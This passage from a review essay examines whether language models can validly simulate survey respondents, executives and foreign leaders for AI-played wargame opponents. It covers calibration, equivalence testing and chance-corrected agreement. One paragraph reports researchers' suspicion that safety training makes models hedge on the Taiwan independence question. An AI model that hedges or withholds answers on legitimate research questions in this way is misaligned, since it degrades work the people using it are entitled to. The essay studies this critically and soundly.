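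The CIA used a version called Policon in the 1980s. Stanley Feder, who worked on it there, reported that its forecasts were accurate about 90 percent of the time. He also reported that the agency's conventional analyses scored well, but that Policon was more precise, hitting the "bull's eye" twice as often. The 90 percent figure on its own therefore exaggerates what the model added. Critics also object that outsiders cannot check much of the record, because many of the forecasts were made for intelligence agencies or private clients.

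European Union legislation allowed a more open test. Robert Thomson and colleagues asked specialists for the governments' positions on dozens of proposals. In a 2006 book, they compared the predictions of several models. An average of the positions, weighted by each government's influence and interest, was more accurate than Bueno de Mesquita's model. In 2011, Bueno de Mesquita responded with a new model, which outperformed its competitors in most of his own tests on European data.

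Much of Policon's accuracy may have come from the information specialists supplied. A language model playing a leader from a detailed dossier has the same kind of help, so the dispute suggests that the model should at least do better than a simple rule applied to the same dossier.

### Simulations built from language models

Since 2023, many researchers have replaced the hand-written rules of agent-based models with language models. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) ask whether this solves those models' old problems. Their article is the journal version of the review discussed earlier, which found that most studies relied mainly on subjective judgement for validation.

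The review classifies checks as external or internal, and as objective or subjective. External checks compare the simulation with something outside it, such as data or a panel of judges, while internal checks examine only the simulation. Objective checks use measurements and statistics, and subjective ones use someone's impression. For example, asking people whether an agent seems human is external and subjective, while changing a parameter and measuring the effect is internal and objective. Showing that the simulation matches real behaviour requires an external, objective comparison, so neither of these checks is enough.

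Even the most rigorous studies in the review fell short of operational validity, Sargent's standard of sufficient accuracy for the intended use, partly because researchers often test something other than what they go on to claim. *GABM Validity*, citing the same review, criticizes the checks in individual papers as often ad hoc and barely related to the simulation's final outcome. In the sanctions example, researchers would make this mistake if they asked diplomats whether the simulated ministers' speeches sound authentic, then relied on the model to decide whether to keep the first government out.

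*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* argues that language models may make validation harder. Nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Models often turn social groups into exaggerated stereotypes. An agent may also "remember" events that never happened to it in the simulation. A language model could also reproduce the sanctions curve because its training data included an account of the sanctions, in which case the match would not come from copying or parliamentary calendars.

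Larooij and Törnberg finished their search for papers on 27 March 2025, so their review does not cover simulations that use models released since then. Newer models may stereotype less and keep track of events better, but those improvements would not make their decisions easier to trace. More recent training text also describes more of the cases that a researcher might use as a test.

Defenders of language models can point out that the older models were not well grounded either. The agents in those models followed a few simple rules, which modellers often chose because they seemed sensible, and social scientists doubted that people behave that way. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists the claimed advantages of language models, including flexible behaviour and human-like reasoning, alongside concerns about bias, lack of variety and validation. It suggests that whether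 to use them at all may not be the central question. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers* (2025), Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues, who belong to the older social-simulation community, also see productive uses for language models despite their worries.

These replies defend the method's potential more than the validation done so far. *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, says the field has no agreed way to validate such simulations and should develop shared benchmarks and open data before it expands. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to audit the simulations before drawing scientific claims from them.

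Some researchers have started with experiments already run on people. They adjust the agents until the spread of their answers matches that of the human participants before using them to explore new conditions. This brings back calibration against real data, and if people later face the new conditions too, their answers can properly test the agents. The method is practical for agents that represent the general public, but not for those that represent heads of government.

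## Does success at simulating survey respondents carry over to leaders?

Much of the evidence that language models can imitate people comes from surveys. Researchers have a model answer survey questions in place of people and call the set of answers a silicon sample. They can check it by asking real people the same questions, which nobody can do with a foreign head of government. If good results with the public also held for leaders, builders of AI-played opponents could use this evidence.

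### The original method

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples in 2023, using GPT-3, which is now several generations old. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Argyle's team turned the profiles of real respondents to an American election survey into short backstories and had the model answer as each person. In the hardest test, the model received a respondent's answers to 11 questions and had to predict the answer to a twelfth. The team then compared the patterns in the real and simulated answers. For example, if ideology and vote were closely linked among the real respondents, they should be just as closely linked among the simulated ones.

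Argyle and colleagues say a model has algorithmic fidelity if, with the right prompt, its answers reflect the attitudes and experiences of a particular group of people. The term applies to groups. As Ku and colleagues point out, Argyle and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that their tests "do not evaluate correspondence at the individual level".

Much newer models still have trouble simulating groups. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey. They gave the model 14 facts about each person, such as age, religion and job, and generated 30 sets of answers per person. Across 27 questions, the simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Lam and colleagues consider moderately accurate. Simulated people gave the same answers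 as their real counterparts only about 40 percent of the time.

The simulated answers also varied too little. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), the real Singaporeans rated benefit fraud 2.51 on average. The simulated average was 1.00, so practically every simulated person said it was never justifiable. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues (2026) also found that simulated respondents made some opinions look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. An AI-played opponent with the same fault would leave out the less likely decisions that a planner most needs to prepare for.

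### Predicting the results of experiments

The most impressive results come from simulating experiments in which researchers show people different messages and compare their responses. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, Nature, 2026) covers 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans who had seen each message, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

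Memorised results are unlikely to explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its predictions were around twice as large as the real effects. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true figure. A planner might learn from such a model which of two warnings would work better on the American public, but not whether either would work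 well enough to be worth issuing.

Cui and colleagues tested language models on a broader set of 156 published studies in psychology and management. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models also produced a significant effect in up to 83 percent of cases where the human studies had found none.

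If researchers tried 100 changes that affect people and 100 that do not, a model with these two rates would react to 81 of the first group and 83 of the second, so its reactions would not help identify which changes matter. Models may do somewhat better than this, because both figures are maximums and may come from different models, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Even so, an AI-played opponent's reaction when a planner adds a naval escort is weak evidence that the real government would react.

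Models also have more trouble reproducing interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* describes what appears to be an earlier version of Cui's work, in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of main effects in 154 experiments but only 47 percent of interactions. Interactions are common in crises. For example, a threat may deter a leader who feels secure at home but provoke one who doesn't.

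### Predicting individuals

Leaders are individuals, so tests of how well models predict individual people are more relevant than tests on averages. Ku and colleagues ran such a test using a survey taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open models a respondent's background and answers to 28 questions, then asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the overall distribution of answers to each of the 14 questions.

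The best model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, was right 52 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 47 percent of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical method that Ku and colleagues trained on about 960 respondents to the same survey, reached 58 percent. They consider it notable that a model with no such training came so close. But even with 28 of a person's answers, the model was only five or six points more accurate than a guess that ignores the individual.

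The models did worst on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, the question closest to international politics. Their accuracy averaged 23 percent, against 56 percent for the random forest. The question's 11-point scale makes exact answers harder to predict, but the random forest was tested on the same scale. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. If so, a model could imitate a politician well on domestic policy and poorly on the issues that lead to crises.

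More information about a person can help. A digital twin is a simulation of one real person, built from material such as interviews or earlier survey answers. Hullman and colleagues describe two large projects that used them. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and had their twins answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The twins matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues, with 2,058 people, reported a similar figure of 88 percent for behavioural economics experiments.

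These percentages are easy to misread. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers and their twins match 68 percent, the twins score 85 percent (68 divided by 80). But the twins could get many of those matches by giving common answers. In the Taiwanese survey, choosing the most common answer, without using any information about the person, is 80 percent as accurate as the random forest.

Other work on twins has been less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their human originals in studies whose plans the researchers had registered in advance, and found five systematic distortions. Gupta (2026), in the Science News article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a new study that also found twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

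A twin meant to predict decisions may be better built from a person's earlier decisions than from their opinions. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people make choices in several of 12 tasks, including gambles and games about sharing money. They trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. For people who were not in the training data, its error score was 4 to 10 percent lower than that of Centaur, an earlier model trained on psychology experiments that did not follow the same people across tasks. It did better even when the two tasks were quite different.

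This is a modest success at predicting a new decision from old ones, which is what matters when simulating leaders. It depended on hundreds of people who had each made many choices in more than one task, so that the model could learn how the tasks relate. There is no comparable group of heads of government who have all faced, for example, the same trade dispute and the same border crisis.

### How much depends on the researcher

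Anyone who builds a silicon sample has to choose a model, a prompt and settings. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter by simulating 85 people in 252 ways. The 85 had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The simulations varied in the model (from GPT-3.5 to small versions of GPT-5), the randomness of its answers, the amount of background information and whether the questions came together or separately.

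Among the real people, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate version, which used GPT-3.5, gave 0.24, but raising the randomness setting changed this to −0.18, and lowering it gave zero. A good result on one measure also did not reliably predict good results on the others. Versions that ranked people more accurately were, if anything, slightly worse at estimating the correlation.

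Eighty-five people are a small sample, so the human correlation is itself uncertain. When Cummins split the people into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human one by 0.26, so on average they were hardly worse than a small human sample. But the results varied so much between versions of the simulation that a researcher who tries several can find one that supports almost any conclusion. Cummins also repeated Argyle's 11-question test with 66 versions, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

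Researchers simulating a survey can use the human answers to see which versions have failed. A team building an AI-played president has to choose between versions without any answers from the president, so it will tend to keep the one that looks right to the team. Consistent results would not show that the version is accurate either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey on meat alternatives in three weekly waves and generated 21 simulated versions with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulations became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones.

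### Resemblance and calibration

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated people. One is to show that the model's answers resemble human answers in some cases and then trust the model in similar cases without human data. The other, statistical calibration, is to collect some human answers every time and use them to correct the model's answers.

Trusting a model because its answers resemble people's requires two conditions. First, the model must not have seen the test cases in training, or its score will be too high. Researchers rarely check this. In a review of 53 studies that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one compared the model with people on new scenarios. Second, the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose a model slightly overestimates donations by one party's supporters and underestimates the other party's by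 the same amount. Its overall average will be correct, but the difference between the parties will be wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, yet the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

A researcher could confirm the second condition only with the human answers that the model was supposed to replace. Calibration accepts this and uses a smaller number of them. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

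average model answer + average of (human answer − model answer) in the human sample

Suppose a model simulates a whole country and 70 percent of its answers favour sanctions. Researchers then ask 100 randomly chosen citizens, and 54 are in favour. The model had predicted 66 for the same 100 people. It was 12 points too high, so the calibrated estimate is 70 − 12, or 58 percent.

The result is higher than the 54 percent in the human sample because the model predicted less support among those 100 people (66 percent) than in the whole country (70 percent). This suggests that the sample happened to include too many opponents, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Researchers can apply only part of the four-point adjustment, or none of it if the predictions are worthless.

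With the best weighting and an unlimited number of model answers, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² of its value with human answers alone, where r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for the same people. Adding the model's answers to 100 human answers therefore gives the same precision as 100/(1 − r²) human answers alone, which is about 133 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 360 at 0.85.

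The 0.85 from the work on experiments describes how well GPT-4 predicted differences between groups. Individual answers are much harder to predict, so the 0.85 is no reason to expect the larger gain. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and that the combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Another team, starting from 100 human answers to two large social surveys, gained up to 14 percent. Gains of that size correspond to a correlation of only about 0.35.

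In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several versions of calibration improve precision, and provide software for dividing a budget between human and simulated answers. They say that replacing people entirely is unreliable, but argue that model predictions can improve experiments if used alongside human data.

### From a population to one leader

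Calibration needs real answers from the people being simulated, and a particular leader may have given none. Past decisions are the nearest substitute, but few are comparable with the one being simulated. Even with ten comparable decisions, if simulated and real decisions correlated at the 0.35 seen in surveys, adding the simulation would make the estimate only about as precise as one based on eleven real decisions. The estimate would also be an average, such as how often the leader retaliates, rather than a prediction of what the leader will do next time.

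Researchers could survey other people instead, such as the leader's compatriots or former officials, but the correction would then move the model toward that group's average. Former officials might be closer to the leader than the public is, although expertise made little difference in Green and Armstrong's forecasting experiments. Nobody could measure the remaining gap between the group and the leader.

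A more basic difficulty is that errors can cancel out over a population. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 voters supports a treaty.

| | Model predicts support | Model predicts opposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who support it | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Voters who oppose it | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The model gets the national result exactly right because 200 mistakes in one direction offset 200 in the other, but it is wrong about 40 percent of the voters. If only the president's view matters, that 40 percent is the relevant figure. Nothing offsets a mistake about the president, and running the model repeatedly doesn't change that.

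The same applies to the experiments in Nature. Each effect is a difference between averages over many people, so differences in how individuals respond largely cancel out. A planner predicting how one leader will respond to a warning cannot average out those differences.

Leaders may also be unlike the people whom models simulate best. Hullman and colleagues cite research by Liu and colleagues showing that models are less consistent when a persona holds an unexpected view, such as a conservative who welcomes immigration. Richard Nixon, an anti-communist who opened relations with communist China, would be such a persona. Hullman and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that models answering as members of a demographic group tend to give answers closer to what outsiders expect of that group than to what its members say. If this carries over to governments, a model playing a foreign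 leader would reproduce outsiders' picture of that leader, which is often what a wargame should test.

On the other hand, a head of government leaves far more public text than an ordinary survey respondent, in speeches, interviews and memoirs, and a model may have been trained on most of it. This should help the model reproduce the leader's vocabulary and stated positions, but perhaps help it less to predict decisions, since leaders choose their public words for effect.

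### Virtual chief executives

Like political leaders, company bosses are few, busy and careful about what they say. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues, 2026) simulated the chief executives of pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms with OpenAI's tools. The researchers began with 25 executives and collected their interviews, their statements in annual reports and news articles about them. A text-analysis program used this material to score each executive on five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

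The team built four versions of each executive, based on biographical facts alone, the texts, the moral scores with the biographical facts, or the moral scores with the texts. Each version then filled in a standard questionnaire about the same five concerns. The version with scores and biographical facts did best. Its answers correlated with the scores at 0.60 to 0.67 for four concerns, but at only 0.18 for authority.

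This result is less impressive than it looks, because the questionnaire tested whether the model would repeat the scores in its prompt. The version given only the texts had to infer the executive's values, and its answers agreed little with the scores. Either the model or the scoring program could have misread the texts, and we can't tell which without the real executives' answers.

Garzon-Vico and colleagues then simulated 181 executives and gave them six dilemmas about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save many. They compared the results with those of 307 people in an earlier study of the same dilemmas. Many of the links between moral concerns and judgements did not differ significantly from the human ones. The clearest exception was concern about harm, which had less influence on whether the simulated executives accepted the sacrifice than it did among the human participants.

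The team regards this difference as a realistic "CEO flavor", arguing that executives tend to reason in a detached, calculating way. That may be true, but the team compared the virtual executives only with ordinary participants. If similarity to those participants shows that the simulation is human and difference from them shows that it is executive, hardly any result could count against it. The links between moral concerns and judgements were also weak and unstable. When the team told the virtual executives to consider one moral concern at a time, several effects changed direction from run to run, and the five concerns together explained at most about 5 percent of the variation in judgements. Telling them to consider all five at once made the results steadier, but the concerns then explained even less of the variation.

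A stronger test would use decisions the executives actually made, such as whether to withdraw a drug after reports of side effects, and would leave those decisions out of the prompt. The same goes for a simulated head of government.

### The case for simulating people who cannot be surveyed

Some researchers think language models are particularly useful for studying elites. Garzon-Vico and colleagues argue that top managers are hard to study because access is limited, samples are small and selective, and managers worry about their own image. A simulated executive does not get tired or worry about appearances, and researchers can give it the same ethical dilemma as often as they like. They intend their method to complement research on real managers, not to replace it.

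These are good reasons to want a simulation, but without access to the real leader, no one can check it. The virtual leader's explanations cannot replace that check, although Garzon-Vico and colleagues count them among the advantages. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' explanations failed to mention parts of the prompt that had changed the models' answers.

A more defensible use is to have the model suggest possibilities and then look elsewhere for evidence about each one. Hullman and colleagues discuss doing this to choose which experiments to run on people. In one set of four simulated experiments they describe, including an auction and bargaining over a mug, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. In a wargame, an AI-played leader might produce a response the planners had overlooked.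 They would still need specialists, intelligence or the historical record to judge how likely it is.

Better models may narrow the gap for the public. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments and improved the match with human answers by 36 percent in studies that the models had not seen. In the Taiwanese survey, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly outperformed one with 120 billion, so size alone did not help. People's inconsistency also limits accuracy, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would change two weeks later. A developer can alter or withdraw a commercial model without notice, as Bickley points out, so a validated simulation may not stay the same.

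Simulated leaders are easier to test than a simulated public in one respect, because their predicted decisions can be checked against real ones. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon samples, but he distinguishes measuring an opinion from forecasting an event that someone can count. Nobody has to interview voters to forecast an election, and any method is acceptable if its forecasts are accurate. A leader's decision to sign a treaty or close a border is such an event, so builders of an AI-played leader can test its predictive validity by recording its predictions in advance and comparing them with what the leader does. Establishing the model's accuracy would take many decisions, but each would be direct evidence about the person it represents.

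## Do AI players choose what human players choose in the same game?

Officers, officials and students are willing to take part in experiments, unlike foreign leaders, so researchers can give them a wargame, give a language model the same briefing and choices, and compare the decisions. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human vs. Machine* with 214 people from government, the armed forces, intelligence and academia, who played in 48 teams. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

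### A crisis near Taiwan

The players took the roles of senior American officials advising the president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan and had fired light weapons at one of its helicopters. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, to limit damage to the ships and to avoid escalation.

In the first move, each team chose rules of engagement, including how far to rely on a new AI-controlled defence system, from seven options such as "Hold fire unless fired upon". By the second move, the president had set the system to automatic, whatever the team had advised, and it had killed Chinese fishermen. The team then chose from 14 responses that ranged from diplomacy to invasion. In both moves, teams could pick as many options as they liked.

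Three details varied between teams: how accurate the system was, how well its crew was trained, and whether China seemed set on escalating or on keeping the status quo. Each model played each of the eight resulting versions of the crisis ten times, for 80 games per setting. One model wrote the whole discussion among a team's six members and then gave the team's decisions.

Lamparth and colleagues counted an action as a match if the model and the human teams did not differ significantly in how often they chose it.

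| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that match the humans (of 21) | | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Weapon accuracy changed the choices | No | No | No | No |
| Crew training changed the choices | No | Yes | No | No |
| China's posture changed the choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aggressive in move two after aggression in move one | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Aggressive in move two after restraint in move one | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

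Which model looks most human depends on the measure. The oldest model matched the human players on the most actions. Human teams that began with restraint were much less likely than other teams to turn aggressive later, and GPT-4 came closest to reproducing that difference.

In the first move, all three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the humans did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI system pick targets while a person decided whether to fire. In the second move, all three models were more likely than the humans to increase domestic weapons production. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up reservists or draftees, GPT-4 favoured collecting domestic intelligence, and GPT-4o favoured clandestine operations.

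Other researchers have oversimplified these results. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises, describes Lamparth's models as "significantly more aggressive than human participants". Lamparth and colleagues wrote only that the models "can be more aggressive", and they found no clear pattern in the second move. Their aggression score also counts intelligence gathering and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" as aggressive, a classification they call subjective.

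In the simulated discussions, each official typically spoke once, gave a preference and agreed with everyone else, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to debate did not help, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5.

Even so, longer discussions made the models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the humans but took GPT-4o past them. They also led all three models to choose more actions in total, which moved them further from the humans. Lamparth and colleagues chose a discussion length of about 1,050 words per move after seeing these results, so the match counts are not a completely independent test.

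In a deliberately crude check, Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist", then as an "aggressive sociopath". They found no significant difference in either move for any model, which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on persona prompts. With 80 games per setting, they could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points, but personalities this extreme should produce a much larger one. Hogan and Brennen's hawks and doves did behave differently, perhaps because their prompts set goals for the leaders rather than describing temperaments.

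### Why a match may not be a match

People often mistake a non-significant difference for a match. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to show one.

Suppose 24 of the 48 human teams impose sanctions (50 percent), and a model does so in 50 of its 80 games (62.5 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +30 points. The action counts as a match because the interval includes zero, but the data fit a difference of 25 points just as well as they fit no difference.

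An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a difference would be too small to matter, say 10 percentage points in either direction. The test must then rule out both that the model imposes sanctions at least 10 points more often than the humans and that it does so at least 10 points less often. It does if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10. In the example, the interval runs from −2 to +27, so the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

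Setting the margin requires judgement. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect anyone would care about. For a wargame, this could be the smallest change in the odds of sanctions that would make a planner choose differently. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether models can replace people who label data, sets the margin as a fraction of the usual variation between humans.

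Forty-eight human teams are too few to test a 10-point margin on an action that about half of them choose. The 90 percent confidence interval for the human rate alone extends about 12 points either way, and running more simulated games would not narrow it. Even with unlimited simulated games and identical observed rates, the test would need at least 68 human teams.

The match counts changed when the human sample grew. In the version that Lamparth and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2024, which had 107 experts in 21 teams, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 on 8. When the number of teams more than doubled, the counts rose to 16 and 10. They should have fallen, because a larger sample makes real differences easier to detect.

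The reported responses to the three varied details also differ between the two versions. In the conference version, both models reacted to the weapon's accuracy but not to the crew's training. Many other figures for the two models are the same in both versions, which suggests that the analysis changed rather than the simulated games.

### Agreeing by not reacting

Equivalence tests also have a weakness, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) demonstrate in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* using the 70 survey experiments whose results GPT-4 had predicted well. They took 156 comparisons from those experiments and tested whether GPT-4's predicted effect was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human one. GPT-4 passed on 58 of them (37 percent). A dummy predictor that always predicted no effect passed on 46 percent, because many of the human effects were close to zero.

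However, GPT-4 passed 16 comparisons that the dummy failed. A simulation with the same noise but no response to the messages would be expected to pass fewer than two of these. The 16 are much better evidence than the 42 that both GPT-4 and the dummy passed.

A newer model had the same problem. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 stand in for the participants in two experiments on climate opinion, where people learn how many of their compatriots support climate action. The model and the dummy both passed the equivalence test on three measures of what people intended to do. The information was meant to change beliefs about what other people think. Those beliefs moved by 0.351 standard deviations among the human participants but only 0.065 among the simulated ones.

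The same reasoning weakens one of the better results from the Taiwan game. GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with the human teams about all three varied details, but the humans showed no significant reaction to two of them. A model that ignored those two details would have agreed as well. Only the third, China's posture, tested whether the models react when people do, and a "yes" in that row does not mean that they reacted as strongly. The human "no" is also uncertain, because with the teams split evenly, a shift of more than 20 points in how often they chose an action could have gone undetected.

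### Newer models against students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models: Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral 3, ChatGPT 5.2, Qwen 3.5-Plus and Grok 4.1. It appears to be the latest published comparison with human players in games of this kind, but newer models, including Sonnet 5.5, have since come out.

The human players were students on graduate courses at American universities. Their four exercises covered the Middle East, the rivalry between the United States and China over Taiwan, tension in the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one government or organisation. In each round, it made one economic, one security and one diplomatic choice, each from a menu of three to six actions. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two.

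In the Taiwan exercise, for example, the students playing the United States chose from five economic actions, ranging from sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party (the mildest) to a complete halt to exports of semiconductor technology (the harshest). The students chose the sanctions, as did ChatGPT. Claude, Mistral and Qwen chose the next mildest action, pressing allies to limit trade with China. Gemini cut technology exports by 10 percent and Grok by 50 percent. Only ChatGPT scored a match, because the measure counts every other action as a mismatch, however close it is to the students' choice.

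In the table, the corrected columns show what each agreement rate would be worth if every menu had contained four equally likely options.

| | Round one | Corrected | Round two | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
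| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.03 |

These rates come from only 63 choices in the first round and 45 in the second, so small gaps between models could be due to chance. Gemini's rate of 0.54 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.42 to 0.66.

### Correcting for chance

A player who picks at random from four options will match the students a quarter of the time. The usual correction subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over it:

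corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini's first-round score is (0.54 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.39. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. When the options are equally likely, this measure is Bennett's S, which *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes as one of the earliest corrections for chance.

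The result depends on how chance agreement is defined. Corrected for chance, Gemini's 0.54 would fall to 0.31 if every menu had three options and to 0.45 if every menu had six. The assumption that all options are equally likely matters even more. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes chance agreement directly. Researchers infer it from a model of how people would have chosen without whatever the researcher is looking for.

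Suppose the students and a model both prefer mild measures. Whichever country they are playing, each picks the mildest of four actions 70 percent of the time and each of the other three 10 percent of the time. They will agree on 52 percent of choices (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) even if neither considers the country. Cohen's kappa, a widely used alternative to Bennett's S, allows for such habits by calculating chance agreement from how often each side picks each option. Agreement of 54 percent would give a kappa of only 0.04 here.

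Solopova and colleagues do not correct the individual models' agreement rates for chance, but they do report Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that allows for chance, for the players as a group. It was 0.41 among the six models and 0.39 with the students included as a seventh player. The drop is small partly because 15 of the 21 possible pairs still consist of two models. If every pair counts equally, the students' agreement with the models is roughly 0.34. The models therefore agreed somewhat more with one another than with the students, so a planner who gets the same answer from several models should not treat those answers as independent opinions.

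### The noise ceiling

It is still hard to say whether 0.54 is good, because no one knows how often a second group of students would have made the same choices as the first. The rate at which two human groups agree on the same task is called the noise ceiling. If two groups playing China would agree on 55 percent of choices, Gemini is about as good a substitute for one group as the other group is, but if they would agree on 90 percent, Gemini is a poor substitute.

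Only one group of students played each actor in Solopova's exercises, so the study could not measure a ceiling. Jaffer and Jones (2024) had the same limitation in *Artificial Instinct*, where they gave another Taiwan crisis to GPT-4 and only one committee of people.

Lamparth and colleagues had enough teams to divide the 48 at random and compare the halves, but they report no such comparison. Two random samples from the same pool of experts would differ significantly on about one action in 20 by chance, so the halves should match on roughly 20 of the 21 actions. By that standard, GPT-3.5, which matched on 16, is fairly close, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o fall far short. Teams from different backgrounds, such as officers and diplomats, might match each other on fewer.

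The sensible ceiling for an AI opponent's score depends on what the opponent is for. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes the agreement that a typical person reaches with other people from the higher agreement that an ideal model without individual quirks could reach. In the survey-ship example, a perfect copy of the government scored 58 percent, and an opponent that always chose the government's more likely move scored 70. The target is therefore 70 percent for a forecast but 58 for an opponent meant to behave like the government, since a higher score suggests that the opponent is too predictable.

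Researchers outside wargaming often measure the ceiling, meaning how closely one group of people matches another. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), on how people and models understand abstract words, uses the correlation between two independent panels of people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulates experiments on business decisions and compares whole distributions of answers, is closer to what a wargame needs. Its benchmark is the average distance between pairs of human datasets. But many studies of simulated people skip this step. Hullman and colleagues found that few of the validation studies they examined considered noise or bias in the human data.

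### Why agreement fell in the second round

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people revise their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated. That may be right, but the study's design allows other explanations.

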